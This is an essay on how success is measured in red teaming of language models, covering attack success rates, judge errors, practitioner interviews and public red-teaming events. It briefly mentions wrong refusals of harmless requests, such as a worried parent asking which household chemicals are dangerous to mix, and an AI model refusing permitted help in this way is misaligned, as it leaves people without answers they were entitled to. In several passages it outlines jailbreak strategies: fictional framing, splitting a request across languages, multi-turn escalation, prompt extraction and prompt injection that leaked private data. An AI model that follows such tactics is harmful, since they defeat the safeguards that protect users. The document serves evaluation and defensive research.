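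They treat an observed success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, and argue that researchers should specify which one. They propose doing so with a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts. The first is a criterion for which replies really count as successes. The second is a distribution of goals, meaning which harmful requests matter and how often each comes up. The third is a set of conditions, such as the attacker's resources and access to the model. In an experiment, the judge stands in for the criterion and the dataset for the distribution of goals.

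Two attack success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its own probability. Accurate measurement doesn't make up for a bad definition. For example, if someone defined a dangerous reply as one containing the word "hibiscus", they could measure it perfectly, but we would learn nothing about safety.

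#### Comparing one attempt with 392

Their main example of incoherence is a comparison published in 2023 by Huang and colleagues, whose attack changes the settings that control how a model chooses its words. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89 per cent for this attack on a version of Meta's Llama 2, against 31 per cent for Zou and colleagues' attack. For their own attack, they collected eight replies at each of 49 settings, used a scoring program to pick the most promising of the 392, and judged that one. For the other attack, they judged a single reply. Even a prompt with a 1 per cent chance of success would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98 per cent of the time.

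Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with the same 100 prompts, but collected 49 replies at every setting. On the larger of two Llama models, the chance that a single reply succeeded was about 20 per cent at nearly all settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made success less likely on many prompts, but gave some prompts that previously had no real chance a small chance per reply, which became a large chance over 49 replies. The settings alone therefore explained little of the attack's advantage on this model. On the smaller model, the success rate for single replies rose noticeably with randomness, so the conclusion is less clear.

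Chouldechova and colleagues then asked whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than repeating the plain request. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreaks, allowing about 50 attempts with each, but had given the plain requests only one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests to the smaller Llama model 50 times, with its replies set to be very random, and got at least one successful reply for 83 per cent of the requests. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak had scored 88 per cent and many of the others less than 60 per cent.

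The two figures come from different judges, and the 83 per cent probably includes many nonsensical responses. Nguyen and colleagues later asked the same Llama model 50 plain requests 100 times each, at a much less random setting. The success rate across requests was 80 per cent using the classifier from Huang and colleagues' work, which Chouldechova and colleagues also used. It was 50 per cent using a language model with StrongREJECT instructions, and about 42 per cent in an informal reading by one of the researchers. The requests differed, so these results cannot be used to correct the 83 per cent. The objection to the original comparison still holds, because a jailbreak given 50 attempts should be compared with a baseline given 50 attempts and scored by the same judge.

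#### Harmless requests and uneven judges

An attack success rate is not a valid measure if the "harmful" requests are not harmful. Chu and colleagues' 160 requests include one for tips on using adult dating apps. A single plain request succeeded between 31 and 52 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and more than 80 per cent of the time in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. They found that answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. Many of the ten begin with "Can you", so a model can answer that it could write campaign emails, for example, without writing any.

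Attack success rates for different categories are also hard to compare when the requests differ in severity. A model may refuse extreme requests about hate speech more often than mild ones about adult content just because the extreme ones are easier to recognise as harmful. The difference between the two rates would then be little help in finding where the model is weak.

The judge's error rates may also differ from one model to another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each truly fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the replies from each. For the first system, the judge catches 76 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 16 per cent of safe replies, so it reports an attack success rate of 46 per cent. For the second, it catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 30 per cent, so it reports 60 per cent. Because equal accuracy doesn't make the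 two rates comparable, researchers have to check both kinds of error separately for every model and every attack, and they rarely do.

Changing the judge has also reversed comparisons in published results. Andriushchenko and colleagues used two judges to score the same attack on two of Anthropic's models. A judge based on fixed rules gave success rates of 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language model gave 64 and 36 per cent. Haiku therefore looked safer under the first judge and Sonnet under the second.

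Mazeika and colleagues hoped to make rates comparable by having everyone use the same procedure. They found that the length of the replies could change the success rate by up to 30 per cent when the judge searched for phrases, so they set a standard maximum length. Chouldechova and colleagues think this leaves the underlying problem unsolved. Adding text to the end of a harmful reply should not normally make it harmless, so the judge is probably making different errors at different lengths. The same procedure can also measure different things in different contexts. For example, a fair comparison of toxic speech in English and French would need the same definition of toxicity but different tests for each language.

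Their argument is a convincing warning about comparing attack success rates, but they do not apply it to red teaming meant only to show that a failure can happen.

### Repairs proposed in 2026

Later papers mostly extend this criticism and suggest ways to act on it. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the number of attempts, because the rate at a single number of attempts can mislead. In one of their tests, an attack that rewrites requests beat one that uses nested fiction by 64 per cent to 32. After they changed the number of attempts, the fiction attack won by 66 per cent to 16. They had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal. They did not repeat the full experiment and do not claim statistical significance.

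*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) proposes multiplying an attack's success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, the attack with the highest rate before correction had the lowest rate after it. That attack takes many samples and needs the judge to accept only one, so it benefits heavily when the judge mistakes failures for successes. The correction doesn't account for successes the judge misses, which can be numerous.

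Another proposal is to report results across many versions of an attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that the best version of an attack can fail on requests where other versions succeed. A developer who fixes only the weaknesses that the best version exploits would miss these. The paper recommends reporting whether the headline rate is typical of the versions tested, and how many more requests the other versions succeed on.

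Work on the judges themselves is also becoming more careful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judging methods and uses the same model for all five that rely on a language model, so that a better model doesn't make a method look better. But its error rates count replies that people labelled "partially successful" as successes. Another team could reasonably count them as failures and get different error rates from the same labels.

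Most of these repairs require more replies, more human labels or both, so a careful rate costs more than a quick one. This weakens one of the main reasons for using a rate, which is its low cost.

### Why researchers keep using it

Souly and colleagues could run a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 requests and score the replies automatically in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. Their human ratings cost $2,500 for 1,361 replies, or about $1.84 each, with five people rating every reply. At that price, rating the 3,756 replies from a dozen jailbreaks would cost about $6,900, and rating the competition's more than two million interactions would cost about $3.7 million. A smaller panel would be cheaper, but human rating would still be too expensive to repeat after every change to a model.

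Developers need to test a model again after changing it. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to resist the attack from Zou and colleagues, and the attack's success rate fell to 5.9 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent on two Llama 2 models. The training also helped against every other attack they tried, but less against those that worked differently from the one used in training. A few successful jailbreaks from a human tester would have shown that the model still had weaknesses, but not how far the training had carried over to other attacks. Comparing rates this way is fairly safe because the goals, attacks and judge stay the same, but it can still go wrong if the training changes the style of the replies and the judge scores the new style differently.

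Shared tests also make it harder for researchers to choose conditions that favor their own method. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different ways of evaluating attacks in earlier papers, with little overlap in the methods compared. They ran 18 attacks on 33 models under one procedure. No attack worked well on every model, no model resisted every attack, and larger models within a family were no harder to attack than smaller ones. Judge errors may have distorted individual figures, but the researchers could not have drawn these conclusions without a common test. This need for a common test is a good reason to reuse datasets for comparison with earlier work, as practitioners told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues they did.

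### What the number assumes

Anyone who uses the rate to measure safety assumes that the goals on the list resemble what attackers want. The people who build a dataset choose its requests based on their own idea of harm, and anyone who reuses the dataset adopts that idea. The list also stays the same while attackers' goals change. A developer can train a model to refuse familiar requests without making it safer against new ones. For this reason, HarmBench sets aside 410 of its 510 behaviours for final testing and forbids people to tune their attacks or defences on them.

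The number of attempts implies a particular kind of attacker. A rate based on one reply fits an attacker who gives up after the first refusal, while the best of 392 replies fits one who has plenty of time and can find the one good answer among hundreds of bad ones. Either may be realistic, but a company that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests should care more about the first few attempts than the last few hundred. Equal numbers of attempts don't guarantee equal effort, because some attacks run other models or long calculations before they send anything to the target.

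A yes-or-no judge also ignores severity. It counts a rude limerick and a workable plan for poisoning a reservoir as one success each. StrongREJECT's finer scores don't solve this, because they measure how specific and convincing a reply is rather than how much harm it could do.

Finally, a simple average gives every goal equal weight, so categories with more goals have more effect on the overall attack success rate. Copyright accounts for 100 of HarmBench's 400 text behaviours. With one attempt at each, a model that reproduced protected text every time and refused everything else would score 25 per cent, while a model that complied only with four requests for help with chemical weapons would score 1 per cent.

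## What do practitioners count as a successful attack?

People who attack language models judge success by what they wanted from the attack. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 of them and found that professional red teamers looked for "failure modes", or ways a model goes wrong, while hobbyists often wanted the model to obey. This is the researchers' summary, and readers can't check it against individual answers.

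One participant got a model to explain how to raise the dead by asking for a poem. The instructions are useless, but the attack fully succeeded for someone whose goal is to make the model obey. Someone looking for failure modes might next ask for a poem about making nerve gas, to test whether the same method gets past a refusal meant to prevent real harm.

Another participant gave a reason to take successes with harmless requests seriously. He didn't think people cared whether an AI says racist things, but he did want to know whether developers who try to stop a model from doing something can stop it. A harmless forbidden subject would test this as well as a dangerous one if safeguards were equally strong on both. But developers presumably work harder on dangerous subjects such as nerve gas than on harmless ones such as necromancy, so success with a harmless request is weak evidence that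 a dangerous one would succeed.

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* takes its title from the hobbyists' kind of success. The participant who liked to call models demons explained that you have to summon the thing first and then will it to do something, though they admitted that no analogy would fit perfectly. The opening prompts summon the demon by setting a task or describing a scene, and the command that follows binds it. The order matters because a language model continues the text it already has, so a command that would look out of place in an empty conversation may look like the obvious next line of a story. An attack can also half succeed, if the model continues the scene but refuses the command.

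It can be hard to confirm even that a model obeyed. If a tester persuades a chatbot to reveal its secret instructions, the chatbot may make some up. A few participants got around this by running the model in a programming environment and writing its standing instructions themselves. One told the model never to give the "Final Answer" and then tried to extract it. Because he already knew the answer, he could see at once whether the reply contained it. But he was testing his own instructions, and a company's product may have better ones.

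### When to stop, and how long a success lasts

In many of the attacks that Inie and colleagues describe, the attacker stopped when the output was "good enough". These attacks had no fixed end point, such as reaching the objective of a security exercise or running out of prompts in a benchmark. The researchers compare them to wicked problems, a term from planning theory for problems, such as street crime, that nobody can define completely or declare solved. Most of the non-professional participants estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, or up to a day if they meant to write about it.

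Practitioners' successes are hard to turn into a rate, partly because people differ in how long they keep trying. Suppose one person gives up after ten failed attempts, while another fails ten times and succeeds on the eleventh. If the rate is the share of goals achieved, the first person's is zero and the second's is 100 per cent, although they may have attacked the same model in the same way.

One interview participant said that any model could be provoked into misbehaving, and he couldn't think of a time when he and his colleagues had failed. *Attack Atlas* (2024), which looks at red teaming from the practitioner's side, also treats success as the expected outcome, because models are unpredictable and anyone can attack them in ordinary language. It criticises academic red teaming for often ending as soon as one attack works. If a patient attacker nearly always gets through, success alone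 reveals little about the model, and developers learn more from how long the attack took, what the attacker obtained and whether anyone can prevent it next time.

Successful attacks also stopped working quickly. Participants saw developers block methods from week to week during the two months of interviews. One had heard that the classic form of prompt injection didn't seem to work at all on Anthropic's model, and wondered whether prompt injection as a whole had lasted only from early to late 2022. But Microsoft's testers later used it to extract private data from an application. Inie and colleagues' distinction between techniques and strategies explains the mistake. Techniques, such as a particular wording, go out of date sooner than the strategies behind them. A note on why a prompt seemed to work could therefore stay useful much longer than the prompt itself, which may be useless a month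 later.

The hobbyists published their attacks, which helped developers block them sooner. People who wanted the model to obey them lost a working attack with each fix, but a red team on the developer's side looks for vulnerabilities so that they can be fixed.

### Doubtful successes

Hobbyists can decide privately whether a reply is good enough, but the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had to label replies as successes or failures for datasets and papers. They found several kinds of reply hard to classify.

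Some attacks worked once and then failed, or worked on one model and not on another. Participants were unsure whether to call such a prompt adversarial. The answer depends on whether they want to claim that a failure is possible or that it is common. Some people called a model "12% toxic" because 12 of 100 regenerated replies were toxic, but they had tested only one prompt. The same model might be 0% toxic with a politer prompt and 80% toxic with a nastier one.

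Replies that contained a refusal followed by the requested instructions were also hard to classify. A judge that searches for refusal phrases would record a failed attack, but a person could ignore the refusal and use the instructions.

Replies that sounded dangerous but were useless were also hard to judge. One participant said that jailbreaks "aren't always as harmful as they seem", and another pointed out that only a professional could tell whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Yet none of the 22 interviewees reported working with anyone outside computer science on red teaming language models. They were therefore least able to tell whether an attack had really succeeded when it involved the subjects where this matters most.

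Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, propose judging separately whether the model did what the request asked and whether the output could cause harm. In their own labels, they weighed the two differently depending on the request. A reply to a request for help with weapons or hacking counted as a success if it gave steps toward the goal, even if the steps wouldn't work. A reply that agreed to explain how to make a bomb but then gave a recipe for sauce did not count. Fake news had to be plausible enough to do damage, so an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla would not count.

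This rule is reasonable, because a model's safeguards have failed if it tries to explain how to build a bomb, and a more capable model might get the details right. But the rule still counts useless bomb plans as successes, so the resulting rate doesn't measure danger. Applying the rule also depends on what the annotator knows. Wan and colleagues note that someone with programming experience can judge whether code would run, but may believe an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

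In some cases the doubt was legal. Two participants in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study couldn't decide whether a model that supplies the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song has infringed copyright. One of them disagreed with HarmBench's copyright labels and removed 100 copyright prompts. For a model whose only fault was reproducing protected texts, this would lower the attack success rate on HarmBench's text behaviours from 25 per cent to zero. Another participant, who was working abroad, didn't know how to classify prompts about smoking cannabis because the law there differed from the law at home.

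Some organisations avoid these doubts by defining success mechanically. An outside expert told Ren and colleagues that he had tested a Chinese government chatbot by writing prompts and checking whether its replies contained any of four or five thousand restricted terms. Two testers would rarely disagree about the result, but a reply that quoted a banned slogan in order to condemn it would count as a successful attack, and a harmful reply that used no listed terms would be missed.

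### Rules, judges and people

The interviewees in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study had several ways of deciding what counted as a successful attack. Some copied the method of an earlier paper. Others took their criteria from the EU AI Act or from Anthropic's and OpenAI's guidelines. One read a sample of replies, noted the patterns, and turned his notes into instructions for a stronger language model, which judged the rest.

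Another used three automated judges. The first looked for harmful words, which he considered a poor method because it missed harmful text and flagged harmless text. The second was StrongREJECT, and he built the third himself. He hoped that each would make up for the weaknesses of the others. How well this works depends on the rule for combining them and on whether they make different mistakes, since a vote doesn't help if they all make the same ones. If three judges each wrongly flag 10 per cent of safe replies, independently of one another, a majority vote wrongly flags about 3 per cent, but counting every reply that any of them flags raises the figure to about 27 per cent.

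A third participant used what he called a triple assessment: first a machine, then rules, then "human eyes". He had learned it from a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

He was one of eight interviewees, out of 22, who had people evaluate or inspect at least some of the replies. One sampled replies to get a sense of how the model behaved, and changed his algorithm accordingly. Another hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to check whether he could trust his automatic classifier.

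Most interviewees trusted human judgement more than a model's, but most also reported no particular criterion for selecting annotators. Some used students or colleagues. One said his annotators had graduate degrees and good English, which help with reading a reply but not with checking whether its chemistry is correct. Only the participant who had used Mechanical Turk mentioned a serious drawback, that anonymous workers might rush through the task to earn money. Human review of this kind can catch an obvious mistake, such as a refusal that a judge has counted as a success, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether instructions would work or whether a request is illegal somewhere else.

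### Complaints about the judges

The participant with three judges complained that language models don't always give the same score to the same prompt. He thought misclassifications were rare, but said an inconsistent method "cannot be trusted" even if it is accurate. If a fixed cut-off is used to decide whether a model is safe, the same model might pass one test and fail when the test is repeated.

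Another interviewee worried that researchers adopt judges without first testing them on the task. This seems more serious than random variation, which largely averages out over hundreds of replies, though it still matters when a decision depends on a single one. If a judge always mistakes parody for misinformation, adding more replies won't correct the error and will make the wrong result look more precise.

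Wan and colleagues show how such mistakes affect results. They reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge to decide what counted as harm. They then gave eight automated judges the same replies from two Llama models. For one of the two attacks they used, the first author also labelled all 1,040 replies by hand.

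The eight judges agreed mostly about attacks that had plainly failed. They were unanimous on 928 of these replies, and 918 of those were replies that every judge rejected. They disagreed about most of the attacks that had worked, since the 112 replies that divided them included 39 of the 48 that the human annotator counted as successes.

The choice of judge could also decide which model looked safer. The success rates were 4.4 per cent for the older model and 1.9 per cent for the newer one under HarmBench's classifier, but 3.5 and 7.7 per cent under OpenAI's moderation tool. Under the human labels they were 4.2 and 5.0 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. HarmBench's classifier had missed many fake news stories and fake reviews, while OpenAI's tool had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The cut-off mattered even with a single judge. When a language model scored replies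 from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6 per cent if scores of 3 or more counted as successes, and 1.3 per cent if only a 5 did.

This experiment has only one human annotator, and HarmBench's apparent difference between the models is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Wan and Alvarado Garcia also led the earlier interview study, so the experiment tests their own interviewees' complaints. Still, Ren and colleagues heard similar doubts from a group recruited quite differently. Eleven of their 15 participants hoped automated tools would help but did not rely on existing ones, and one said that some content still needed manual review.

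### Sixty small successes and one leak

Suppose two teams each send 500 prompts to an online shop's customer-service assistant. The first team discovers that the assistant swears mildly when asked to talk like a pirate. The team sends this request repeatedly with small changes in wording, and 60 prompts succeed, which gives an attack success rate of 12 per cent. The swearing harms nobody. The second team tries many unrelated approaches. Only one prompt succeeds, a rate of 0.2 per cent, but it makes the assistant display other customers' names and addresses.

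The first team's success rate was 60 times as high. The interviews suggest at least five other ways to compare the two findings, although no interviewee listed them together.

NVIDIA emphasises novelty when it contrasts red teaming with benchmarks. A manager in Ren and colleagues' study also wanted novel attacks, and told testers to use their imaginations because engineers would already have fixed any attack described online. That assumption was optimistic, and a team that follows such advice may never find out that an old attack still works.

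Severity depends on both what the attacker gets and how hard it was to get. Inie and colleagues point out that someone who goads a model for twenty messages is unlikely to be shocked when it produces something toxic, but a leak of sensitive information is just as serious if it takes twenty messages. One participant wasn't worried about rude replies that only the attacker sees, but was worried about attacks that made social media bots insult other people.

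The attacks that worked only once lacked reproducibility. A dataset builder who started from realism told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that he first asks what the application is, for example an insurance company's assistant, and chooses his data to suit it. *Attack Atlas* similarly warns that a general-purpose judge of success probably won't fit a specialised task without changes.

Another of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees cared most about fixing weaknesses and thought that many attacks captured only narrow behaviours. A severe attack is not always useful for repair. A tester told Ren and colleagues that his team had broken into a weather-prediction system and paused the sensors connected to its AI. The defenders could not repair the flaw because it lay in the system's architecture.

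| Criterion | What a tester wants to know | What the attack success rate records | Which finding ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Is this a weakness that nobody had found? | Nothing, since near-copies count separately | The leak, unless the shop already knew of it |
| Severity | How much damage could it do outside the test? | Nothing, if the judge only answers yes or no | The leak |
| Reproducibility | Will it happen again? | Something, if testers repeat their prompts | The swearing, until someone repeats the leak |
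| Realism | Would a real user or attacker do this, with the access they have? | Nothing directly; it depends on the choice of prompts | The leak, if an ordinary account is enough |
| Usefulness for repair | What should engineers change, and is it worth changing? | Whether a repair worked, but not what to repair | The leak, if engineers can trace its cause |
| Attack success rate | What share of the prompts worked? | The share itself | The swearing, by 12 per cent to 0.2 |

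The leak is just as dangerous despite its low rate, because a thief who learns the successful prompt can send it without repeating the second team's 499 failed prompts. But the low rate does mean that a test can easily miss such a flaw. If each prompt has an independent 0.2 per cent chance of revealing the leak, another team sending 500 prompts would miss it about 37 per cent of the time (0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

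A manager who looks only at the success rate may also fix the wrong problem. Together, the two teams have 61 successes in 1,000 prompts, or 6.1 per cent. When the teams repeat their tests, the rate falls to 0.1 per cent if the engineers have stopped the pirate from swearing, but only to 6.0 per cent if they have stopped the leak instead, which looks like almost no progress.

### Practitioners who rely on the rate

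Many practitioners use the attack success rate. In Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study, the 20 people who saw red teaming as a search problem relied on it, but not exclusively. Published papers rely on it even more. Of the 76 papers Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported an attack success rate and 11 measured the diversity of attacks. These papers came from academic venues and described their work as red teaming, so the counts may not hold for companies' internal reports.

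Tools for practitioners also report attack success rates. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a red-teaming platform and includes a case study of the Llama Scout model. The results summary gives an attack success rate of 85 per cent, and the paper also uses success rates to compare kinds of attack. *Attack Atlas* criticizes how researchers define success but accepts that large evaluations need an efficient way to measure it.

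The same person may want a rate for one purpose and a closer reading for another. The participant who ran three automated judges also warned that jailbreaks often look worse than they are. For some failures, a rate is the only evidence. Microsoft's testers, for example, could not have learned from a single picture of a male boss whether an image generator favoured one gender.

A success rate would also help the team that found the leak at the online shop. They could send their one successful prompt another 50 times. If 30 of those attempts exposed customers' records, the engineers would know that the first success was not a fluke, and they could compare the rate before and after a repair. But even if all 50 attempts failed after the repair, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 6 per cent, so it would be safer to stop the assistant from reading other customers' records at all.

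## Whose harms does red teaming look for, and who decides?

Most people would agree that an online shop shouldn't show one customer's address to another. Insults, stereotypes, bad medical advice and chatbots that keep flirting are harder to agree about. Testers often settle these questions before they send any prompts, by choosing a dataset that comes with a list of harms. A model that gives bad medical advice can still get a perfect score if medical advice isn't on the list.

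### How a definition of harm enters a test

The people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed defined harm in three ways. Some reused an existing dataset and its categories. Others built a new dataset and usually picked categories from a published taxonomy, or list of kinds of harm. A third group collected conversations between people and models, then sorted them.

Red teamers who reuse a dataset still choose which harms to test. Two interviewees sampled harmful instructions from AdvBench, and one of them took mostly requests for illegal advice, which he called the "most important and most straightforward" kind. He considered fake news about celebrities less severe. That may be true on average, but many illegal acts are trivial, and a fake report that a film star has endorsed an investment could cost people their savings. Importance and straightforwardness are also separate reasons. Illegal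 advice may be easier to recognise than other harms without being more important, and a dataset chosen partly for convenience will contain too much of whatever is easy to label.

Few interviewees challenged the definitions they inherited. The one who deleted 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench was an exception. HarmBench draws on the policies of four AI companies, so anyone who uses the full set adopts some of those companies' judgements. This interviewee replaced their view of copyright with his own. He was entitled to do so, but other researchers cannot compare his overall rate with theirs unless he reports it both with and without the deleted prompts.

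People who start from scratch have more freedom. One interviewee, a research scientist in Israel, wanted to test how models treat stigmas, meaning traits or conditions that people are looked down on for. His team gathered examples by asking people and reading papers, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. This makes sense for an American product, but someone who later downloads the dataset to test a chatbot for Indian users may not realise that an Israeli team left out stigmas it thought Americans wouldn't recognise.

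The third method, collecting conversations, can reveal harms that nobody had listed if researchers choose their categories after reading the conversations. One interviewee fixed 22 categories before his sessions began. Another collected forum posts about a social chatbot and then grouped them into six types of risk. Suppose a chatbot keeps flirting after a user has told it to stop, but never says anything explicit. A researcher with a fixed category for sexual content might pass over the conversation, while one who groups conversations afterwards could create a category for ignoring a refusal. The drawback of grouping afterwards is that another researcher might group the same posts differently.

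Data from real conversations can also depend on somebody else's definitions of harm. One interviewee used OpenAI's moderation tool to find adversarial prompts in a collection, then kept only those whose replies Llama Guard, another classifier, labelled harmful. His dataset could therefore include only harms that both tools detected. If each tool independently caught 80 per cent of the real cases, only 64 per cent would pass both filters, and the missing cases would include the unfamiliar harms that make real conversations worth collecting.

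Testers in companies may have no say in which harms they look for. An outside expert told Ren and colleagues that the government chatbot's restricted terms came from government agencies and from firms that monitor public opinion online. At a social media company, four people each received part of a keyword list to check against comments written by a model. One said their discussions never went beyond the assigned words. A list like this protects the company from embarrassment or punishment but may not protect the people who read the comments.

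### What the tests leave out

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that their interviewees overlooked the context in which people use a model, the type of interaction, and the particular users who might be harmed.

Context includes the law, the culture, the purpose of the product and the language of the conversation. One interviewee asked a model in English whether using a mobile phone for a long time would affect his eyesight. The model replied that he would inevitably ruin his eyes and added, sarcastically, that going blind now would spare him trouble later. When he asked the same question in Chinese, the model told him not to worry and to use his phone as much as he liked.

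Both answers are bad in different ways. A classifier trained to find abuse might catch the English reply but would probably miss the Chinese one, which is friendly but careless. A tester can't tell from one pair of replies whether the language caused the difference, since the model might have answered differently if asked again in English. To find out, the tester would have to repeat the question many times in each language and ask fluent speakers to judge the replies for rudeness and accuracy.

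Another interviewee found that a model might handle a request safely in one language but fail when he split the sentence into phrases and put each phrase in a different language. A third pointed out that a model can respond in a language without using it the way people do. Answering a question with "that's a good question" is normal in English but sounds strange in Korean. Such awkwardness is a product fault, though few people would call it a harm.

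None of the 22 interviewees had brought experts from outside computer science into red teaming, although some had worked with such experts on other projects. One had worked with biologists on drug discovery, and another with cognitive scientists on a different AI project. One interviewee thought red teaming could "naturally collaborate" with the humanities and social sciences. He considered scholars in those fields more sensitive to some ideas than computer scientists are.

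Nineteen of the 22 tested only single prompts and single replies, so they would miss what Alvarado Garcia and colleagues call compositional risk, where steps that are harmless separately do harm together. For example, when the chatbot won't stop flirting, its next compliment is objectionable only because of the earlier refusal. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend assessing a conversation while it is under way, to find the point at which it turns harmful.

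They cite two studies to show that longer tests matter. Singhania and colleagues found certain models 71 per cent more vulnerable after five turns in English. If this is a relative increase, a model that failed on 10 of 100 opening prompts would fail on about 17 by the fifth turn. In a study on mental health, Chen and colleagues found that five of six models answered the user's original harmful question in fewer than two turns in at least one scenario. Such quick failures are worrying, but they are weak evidence for the dangers of long conversations.

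The third omission is the user. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues often found that nobody had asked "risk for whom", and that interviewees assessed harm to a general population rather than to specific groups such as children or old people. They give no count for this, and their sample may exaggerate it. Someone who builds a dataset for anyone to download can reasonably leave it to whoever reuses it to consider particular users. But the people who reused datasets mostly kept the categories they found, so each side could assume that the other had thought about the users when neither had.

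Ren and colleagues asked testers in China whom they were trying to protect. A contractor mentioned people who easily believe others, because misinformation reaches them. A university researcher named teenagers "whose psychological status can be impacted". An engineer who tested a virtual fitting room said "only consumers" of her company's shopping platform. Ren and colleagues call the answers vague and inconsistent.

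The inconsistency seems unimportant, since people who test different products should be protecting different users. The engineer's answer is narrow rather than vague. It leaves out, for example, a woman whose photograph a customer uploads to the fitting room without asking her. The answer about teenagers is too vague to tell a tester whether to look for dieting tips, bullying or a chatbot that discourages a lonely child from making friends.

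Few of these testers used research on actual users. One who did had surveyed users of AI-generated weather and disaster alerts, and he reported that elderly people who received false information once were unlikely to trust the technology again. Ren and colleagues give no figures from the survey, but it suggests a harm that most lists would miss. A false alert that contains nothing offensive could still lead an elderly person to ignore a correct flood warning a month later.

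### Who wanted the output, and who gets hurt

Testers can also sort harms into four cases by asking whether the user was trying to get the output and whether it hurts the user or someone else. A list of forbidden topics doesn't cover these distinctions.

| | The user may be hurt | Someone else may be hurt |
|---|---|---|
| The user tried to get the output | A man goads a chatbot until it insults him | An attacker makes a social media bot insult strangers |
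| The user did not try to get it | A man asks about his eyesight and the model mocks him | An ordinary request for a picture produces a racist stereotype |

AdvBench and similar datasets mostly test the top row, because their prompts openly ask for something forbidden. Testing the bottom row requires ordinary requests from people who mean no harm.

The top left case can be harmful too. A suicidal person who asks for a method is both the one seeking the output and the one who gets hurt. A tester can therefore use the table to look for missing cases, but not to decide which ones to ignore.

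Practitioners know that the bottom row is neglected. One told Singh and colleagues that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users" and that testers act like adversarial users even when the aim is to protect ordinary ones. Another practitioner disliked calling content tests red teaming because it "does cast our users as the adversary".

Developers sometimes use red-teaming datasets to measure how often a model breaks a safety policy and how often it wrongly refuses a harmless request. Singh and colleagues warn that neither rate will necessarily hold in normal use. A wrong refusal can do harm, for example if a model won't tell a worried parent which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. The attack success rate doesn't count wrong refusals, so a model that refused everything would score zero, the best possible result.

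An expert in auditing told Singh and colleagues that testers also need to know what people do with a model. If nobody uses it to make pictures of nurses, he argued, it matters less that the model shows every nurse as a white woman. He wanted testers to imagine possible harms before release and researchers to study users afterwards. Studying users would reveal harms that nobody had imagined, but only after they had happened.

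### What members of the public found

Public red-teaming events are one way to include people whom developers and researchers overlook. Singh and colleagues studied three such events, the largest of which was the DEF CON competition. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, one of the two organisations behind the study, had helped host that competition, so the researchers weren't entirely outsiders.

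The organisers scored the competition like a capture-the-flag contest, in which hackers earn points by completing set challenges. They gave participants 21 kinds of failure to look for, including factual errors, bias and misdirection. Thousands of people could supply examples of harm, but the organisers had already chosen the categories.

One participant, a community college student called GNAReddy in the study, asked a model about her small home town in India, "which even Google doesn't know". She said the model gave a general answer with no specifics. Singh and colleagues describe this as a hallucination, meaning that the model made something up, which is a different fault from being vague. An invented answer could do more harm than a useless, vague one because it could mislead people, for example by sending a visitor to a hospital that doesn't exist.

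Something similar happened at the Greenwood event in Tulsa, which SeedAI and Black Tech Street organised around uses of AI in Black life. A participant asked a language model about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black neighbourhood in Georgia that was flooded when a dam created Lake Lanier. The model couldn't answer. Both participants relied on knowledge that the developer's own testers probably lacked, and neither needed a jailbreak. The developer might still reasonably decide that a model needn't have information about every small town, as long as its responses make clear when it doesn't.

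The third event brought state and local election officials together with experts on AI and elections. An interface showed them five models' answers to the same question, and they judged each answer for bias, accuracy, completeness and harmfulness. Completeness is a useful criterion because an accurate answer about voting could still leave out the registration deadline, and someone who relied on it could miss the chance to vote.

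Singh and colleagues also describe Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge launched in July 2023 to find innocent-looking prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. A request for people eating fried chicken and watermelon produced racist stereotypes of Black people, and prompts containing "full body", "beach" and "ocean" produced nudity. These findings belong in the bottom row of the table, so the public can test for accidental harm if asked. The organisers still had to define "unsafe", but they expected people to disagree about what it covered and wanted the data to account for that disagreement.

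How organisers record disagreement affects whose objections later users of a dataset can see. Suppose ten people judge a picture, seven call it harmless, and the three who object are the only ones who belong to the group it shows. A majority vote would label the picture safe. The three may be wrong, but if the dataset stores only the verdict, later users cannot tell that anyone objected.

Public red teaming events usually examine systems that companies have already built, partly because the events are easier to organise after release. By then it may be too late to ask whether anyone wanted the product or what data it should use. Anthropic has observed that such events tend to find general types of harm and lack clear threat models for the most dangerous areas. This is unsurprising, since visitors know their own towns but rarely have specialist knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen.

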